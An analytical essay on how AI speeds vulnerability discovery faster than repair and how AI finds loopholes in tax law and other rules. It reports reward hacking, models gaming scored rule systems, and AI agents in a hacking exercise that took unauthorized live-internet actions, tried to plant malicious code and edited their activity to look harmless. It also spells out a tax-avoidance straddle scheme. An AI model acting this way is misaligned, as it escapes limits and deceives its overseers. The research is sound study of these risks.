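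VulnCheck has a better case about the burden on maintainers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By VulnCheck's count, 34 of these were public by November 9. Stenberg had rejected 19 of those 34 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort the results themselves. This gets around Anthropic's shortage of reviewers by giving the work to maintainers, who are also short of time.

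The delay in repairs has apparently done little harm so far. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 published vulnerabilities and knows of attacks on only two. It can't tell how many of the unpublished ones attackers have also found.

Murphy and Stone argued in 2025 that writing fixes did not hold most defenders back, because software makers had fixed 96.9% of the zero-days found by Google's research team within the team's deadline. Glasswing suggests that this is no longer true for open-source projects once AI multiplies the number of vulnerability reports. Repair is much faster when an organization fixes its own code. Anthropic says customers using its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed everything Mythos found in Firefox.

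DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gives an idea of how far repair lags discovery when it doesn't depend on overworked maintainers. In the August 2025 final, the competing AI systems found 77% of the flaws the organizers had planted and patched 61%. If both figures are shares of all the planted flaws, the systems repaired about four in five of those they found. Repair still lagged discovery, but by far less than in Glasswing. The contest did not measure how long customers would take to install the patches.

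### Schneier's five unknowns

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier named five things that will affect whether attackers or defenders gain more:

1. How well will AI find flaws in commercial software when it can't see the source code? He expects it to manage soon with only a copy of the product.
2. How much better will AI get at writing secure code?
3. How quickly can AI produce reliable patches, and how quickly can customers install them?
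4. How plentiful are flaws, how easily can AI find the subtle ones, and how well do attackers coordinate?
5. Can defenders stop attackers from manipulating their defensive AI systems, for example by hiding instructions in the data those systems read?

The third bears most directly on repair, and here Schneier is less confident about defense. He doubts that AI can patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a patch often requires a wider understanding of the program and more testing. A patch has to close the flaw and leave everything else working, while an exploit can succeed by making one thing go wrong. In the contest between AI agents on Hack The Box, defenders succeeded less than half as often when they also had to keep their services running.

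Attackers can also reuse one exploit against many targets, while fixing a flaw that several products share may require all their makers to cooperate. This helps explain why Schneier wrote in May that exploiting seems easier than fixing. But he expects the advantage to shift to the defender if AI can write reliable patches and test them in a replica of the customer's system.

### Which systems are easy to repair?

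Schneier and Raghavan divide systems by how easily people can patch them and how easily people can confirm that a flaw is real and that the fix works. A web browser is easy on both counts because its maker can reproduce the problem and send users an update.

Flaws in an industrial controller, which runs machinery in a factory or power plant, are easy to find and fairly easy to verify, but the controller's owner may rarely update it or have no way to modify it. In a cloud platform, thousands of services may run at once and affect one another, so engineers struggle to reproduce a suspected flaw or tell it from a false alarm. Flaws in a simple web application hosted on that platform are easier to deal with, because the application uses standard software and its owner can update it quickly.

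These categories overlap. Schneier and Raghavan also list major internet services among the systems that are easy to patch and verify, though many of these are large distributed systems of the kind they call hard to verify. Still, a company that runs its own service can patch it without waiting for customers to update, so it is better off than a factory with an old controller.

### Legacy systems and trailing-edge organizations

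Murphy and Stone argue that the usual debate over attack and defense doesn't describe most organizations. They start from a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that extra spending tends to help attackers when both sides spend little, but helps defenders when both spend a lot, because defenders can eventually find all the flaws in a fixed system. That requires defenders to spend the money, and what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations" rely on legacy systems, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

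According to Murphy and Stone, these organizations have survived mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI lowers the cost of each attack, so small targets become worth attacking. It also helps attackers find out who runs vulnerable software, and makes it harder for police to identify them from their habits and reused tools.

The two main cases cited to show that repair lags discovery predate modern AI. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Equifax had a patch for Apache Struts in March 2017 and installed it on most of its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Hackers got in on May 13, and Equifax didn't notice them until July 30. An audit years earlier had recommended that Equifax automate patching and keep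 an accurate list of its systems. It had done neither and still depended on employees to remember which software ran where.

These cases show that slow repair can be disastrous, but not that AI will cause many more such disasters. The attack of August 31, 2026 is better evidence that it will, because one operator's AI agents reached hundreds of victims through two recently published bugs.

Some organizations might still decide that an occasional breach costs less than good security. Murphy and Stone reply that an organization that waits for an attack may then find no security staff to hire, and may need years to modernize. Its customers also bear some of the cost when thieves take their data.

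### What could shorten or prevent exposure

Automatic updates remove most of the customer's delay and could have protected many of WannaCry's victims. But they can't help against a zero-day, and they never arrive if the product's maker has gone out of business. Many companies run software they wrote themselves, so they have no vendor to send updates. Others have good reason to test updates before installing them, because a faulty one could stop machinery or an essential business system.

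Schneier and Raghavan recommend shielding systems that nobody can patch. An industrial controller should sit behind a strict firewall that its owner updates constantly, and each part of a connected system should have only the access it needs. Schneier also imagines AI that inspects incoming data and blocks attacks before they reach old software. Shielding leaves the flaw in place for anyone who gets through, and the shield may have flaws of its own. Kutscher reports that spies target routers and remote-access devices, which usually lack monitoring software, and that one of their hidden programs remained in victims' networks for nearly 400 days. A company also can't shield a system it has forgotten. AI could help by using network traffic to keep an inventory of systems. Murphy and Stone think such an inventory might have revealed Equifax's old application.

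Adkins and colleagues imagine organizations using AI agents to find and patch flaws in all the software they use, including other companies' products, without waiting for the vendor. This would shorten several of the slow steps in repair, but it would raise the question of who pays if a customer's patch breaks the product, and attackers might manipulate the AI making the repairs. Equipment that can't accept new software would still need to be shielded from attacks.

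The fourth approach is to give defenders the strongest models first, as Glasswing does. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join. Early access helps organizations that can act on what they find, such as Mozilla, but the head start may be short. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* reports that by mid-May AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, to be comparable to Mythos. Organizations outside the program benefit only if they install patches that its members release, and trailing-edge organizations are slow to do so.

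## Can AI find loopholes in tax codes, markets and other rules?

Schneier's long-term hope for software depends on patching, but laws and regulations are much harder to patch. He argues that AI will hack them too. A tax code, like a program, takes in information and produces a result, and rules this complex contain unintended loopholes. In his view, AI can search for these loopholes faster than lawyers and accountants can, and legislatures take years to close them, so whoever finds one can profit for a long time.

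Schneier applies the argument to sports, politics and finance as well as tax. His examples include hockey players who curved the blades of their sticks to get faster shots, which the rules did not forbid because nobody had thought of it, and politicians who filibuster bills and draw voting districts to favor their own party. He expected AI to start with finance, where the rules already suit a computer, and imagined giving it the world's financial data, laws and news along with the goal of "maximum profit legally". The essay drew on a book he was writing, *A Hacker's Mind*, which TechSpective (2026) describes as a look at loopholes in "the rules we all live by". In *When AI Becomes the Hacker* (2021), an interview about the essay, he called the idea of AI hackers "super speculative".

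### Does every set of rules have loopholes?

US tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000. Much of the complexity comes from how the parts interact, as in software. Schneier argues that some loopholes will always remain. He cites the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who he says proved in 1930 that all mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent. Schneier believes this is true of systems more generally.

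Gödel's theorem applies only to formal systems that can express basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If such a system is consistent, it contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. The theorem doesn't apply to some simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. A tax code isn't a formal system of this kind, and a loophole is not much like an unprovable statement. The Double Irish, for example, relied on laws that gave clear answers.

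So Gödel's work offers an analogy but no proof. The premise holds without it, because people who write rules can't foresee every situation the rules will apply to. In his DEF CON talk of August 2026, Schneier said that even the best-designed rules will be incomplete, inconsistent or ambiguous.

The 2021 essay says that flexible norms are easier to hack than rigid rules because they are open to more interpretations. It also says that ambiguity will protect many systems from AI in the near term. These claims seem to conflict, but both could hold in 2021, when a lawyer could exploit a vague phrase by arguing for a convenient reading and a program could do little with it. That protection lasts only until machines can handle vague language. If flexible norms really are easier to hack, the vaguest systems will then be the most exposed.

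I'm less sure they are easier to hack.

A vague standard gives a hacker more to argue with, but it also gives a judge or referee more room than a precise rule would to reject a use that follows the wording while defeating the purpose.

### From formal rules to plain text

In 2021 Schneier assumed that before an AI could hack a set of rules, someone had to put the rules into a form a computer could process. The AI would also need a goal and feedback on its performance. Some researchers still work this way. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles let virtual agents explore a formal model of the law and treated the profit from each sequence of actions as a sign of a possible tax scheme. Translating law into such a model is slow and expensive. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, describes a class he co-taught at Yale on the logic tools that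 computer scientists use to verify software. He expects machines that apply rules more strictly than the people who wrote them to find loopholes before lawyers can.

Language models have removed the need for translation, at least for tax law. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known US tax-avoidance strategies, most of them from a public Internal Revenue Service list. For each, they gave two models the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, but none of the steps. A tax expert graded the strategies the models wrote. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 that worked under the law provided, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced seven.

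One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which pools several parties' money, and a straddle, a pair of bets in which one side gains what the other loses. Suppose one bet loses $100 and the other gains $100. The taxpayer owns 90% of the fund when the fund sells the losing bet, so the taxpayer receives $90 of the loss. The other parties then put in more money, which cuts the taxpayer's share to 10%. When the fund sells the winning bet later in the same tax year, the taxpayer receives only $10 of the gain. The taxpayer can then claim a net loss of $80, even though the two bets together broke even.

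In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), the same three researchers recalled their 2022 prediction that AI would devise tax strategies from legal text alone, and announced that "that day has arrived". But they had given o1-preview a good deal of help by picking out the few legal provisions that made a known strategy possible. Someone searching the whole tax code would have to find the right combination first.

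Feedback on tax strategies is still hard to get. A hacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, but checking a tax strategy takes legal research by people who often charge more than $1,000 an hour. Models were poor substitutes for these experts. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of 36 known strategies so that the strategy could not work, three leading models of 2025 each still classified between 12 and 20 of them as viable. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of what AI can do now.

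Evidence from outside the US is thinner. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) quotes researchers who used language models to find "a substantial number" of vulnerabilities in German law. They believe nobody had recorded any of these before, and they published only examples they thought would do no serious harm if used.

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier said he was confident that major investment banks were already secretly using AI to search tax codes for loopholes. He offers no evidence for this conjecture, but it is plausible because banks can afford both the search and lawyers to discard the ideas that fail. He expects those lawyers to justify the remaining loopholes and market them to wealthy clients.

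### Courts and tax agencies as a defense

A court can reject a transaction that follows the letter of tax law, for instance because its only purpose is to avoid tax. Software lacks this defense, because a computer runs whatever its code permits. The researchers who searched German law say that courts block most legal exploits through interpretation. A count of loopholes found by AI will therefore overstate how many work.

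The defense works only when someone challenges the transaction. Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish a "correct" strategy, which would survive in court, from a "viable" one, which has enough legal basis that the taxpayer may avoid penalties if it fails. Many strategies in use are viable but not correct, and the taxpayers who use them hope they won't be audited. AI could therefore do damage by producing more merely viable strategies than tax agencies and courts have time to examine.

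Agencies can sometimes close a loophole without waiting for the legislature. The 2017 US tax law capped the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, and some homeowners tried to get around the cap by paying their 2018 taxes early. On December 27, 2017, the IRS ruled that most of these prepayments could not be deducted. Schneier gives this example but notes that a ruling can't close a loophole written into the law.

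### Loopholes that nobody asked for

Schneier worries more about reward hacking, in which an AI exploits loopholes without being told to look for them, than about people using AI to find loopholes. In one simulation, researchers wanted an AI to stack blocks and measured its success by the height of one block's bottom face. The AI turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. In another case, a programmer rewarded an AI for steering a robot vacuum without triggering its bumper sensors. The AI learned to drive the vacuum backward because it had no sensors at the back.

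Schneier argues that no instructions can be complete, even though better ones would have prevented either result. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't need to rule out a truckload of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, because the friend understands the context. In the DEF CON talk, Schneier used two legends to distinguish two ways instructions fail. King Midas asked for the wrong thing when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The people who brought the Golem of Prague to life made a reasonable request for protection but set no limits on how the golem should protect them.

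Schneier uses the Volkswagen scandal of 2015 to show how long such a trick could stay hidden. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to detect an emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The deception came to light after scientists at West Virginia University tested the cars on the road. The engineers cheated knowingly and without AI, but Schneier argues that an AI told to maximize performance and pass the test might find the same trick without any engineer knowing.

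Schneier adds that an AI would not realize it was cheating. That was true of the system that flipped the block, but it fits language models less well, since they have read about Volkswagen and can explain what was wrong, though they may still cheat. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would exploit rules without being told to look for loopholes. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with later amendments removed. A model read the rules and the scoring system and proposed plans for getting a high score. A second model simulated the outcomes, and the researchers trained the first model on the resulting scores. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it and continued.

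In the simulations based on real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. In a simulation that rewarded cheap air travel, the model suggested buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover. It also suggested taking only hand luggage and not giving a frequent-flyer number, which might alert the airline.

Liu and colleagues attribute this behavior to training, but their own comparison suggests that training added little. The untrained model found 54% of the same loopholes when it had an equal number of attempts. In 20 simulations of invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, 61% to 52%. The real loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have remembered some of them, though memory can't explain its success in the invented worlds. The simulations had no courts, and the results don't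 measure how much money such plans would make in practice.

The experiment supports Schneier's worry in another way. Models often refused when the researchers asked them directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximize a score. Safeguards that look for bad intentions in a request will therefore miss loopholes that a model finds for a user who has none. When the researchers asked the trained model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

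There is also evidence from outside simulations. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), Schneier quotes an investigation by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had run one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unauthorized action on the live internet targeting real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. Schneier read the institute's instructions and concluded that the agents had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them.

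If he is right, even security specialists failed to write complete instructions for a single exercise. But the agents were exploiting gaps in a prompt, not in a law, and planting malicious code is hardly legal. The 10 runs don't give a general rate either, because one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions. When someone publicly questioned the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which counts against Schneier's view that an AI has no idea it is cheating.

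Schneier dislikes the phrase "going rogue" for such cases. He argues in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026) that it shifts responsibility away from whoever wrote the instructions, often the AI company. The same question of responsibility would arise if a company told an AI to cut costs and the AI found an abusive tax scheme that no manager had requested.

### Testing laws before they pass

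Schneier proposes using the same search for defense. A legislator, journalist or watchdog group could give an AI the text of a bill and publish the loopholes it finds in time to change the wording. Existing laws would remain exposed, as old software does, so he also wants governments to be able to amend laws much faster. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), he adds that AI could help legislators write laws and make them less dependent on lobbyists.

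Some of this work has begun. The Legal Tech Group at the Technical University of Munich has a project on using AI to help draft German tax law. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to IRS researchers and withheld 31 from the public, partly so as not to help people avoid tax. Liu and colleagues also propose testing rules with AI before they take effect, with human experts checking the results. Such a review might have helped with the 2017 tax law, which Congress passed before legislators had time to read it properly. Two of the 36 strategies exploit flaws in its wording.

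Amending rules faster may be less useful than it sounds. When Liu and colleagues continued five of their simulations for 100 rounds, the model kept finding new loopholes even though each success led to a new rule. Many of the new rules banned the wording of a plan but left the underlying trick available. A legislature that patched its tax code this way would make the code longer and more complex, which by Schneier's reasoning creates more loopholes. People and businesses also need tax law to be stable enough to plan around.

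Politics is a bigger obstacle, because people who profit from a tax loophole can lobby to keep it, while criminals who exploit a flaw in Firefox have no say in whether Mozilla fixes it. Schneier's example is carried interest, the share of an investment fund's profits that goes to its managers, much of which the US taxes at the lower rate for capital gains. Several administrations have tried to end this treatment, but lobbyists have persuaded legislators to keep it for decades. Schneier concedes that publishing a loophole does not mean anyone will fix it. Testing a bill before it passes could still help, because fewer people depend on its loopholes at that point, but the lobbyists who asked for a provision will defend it from the start.
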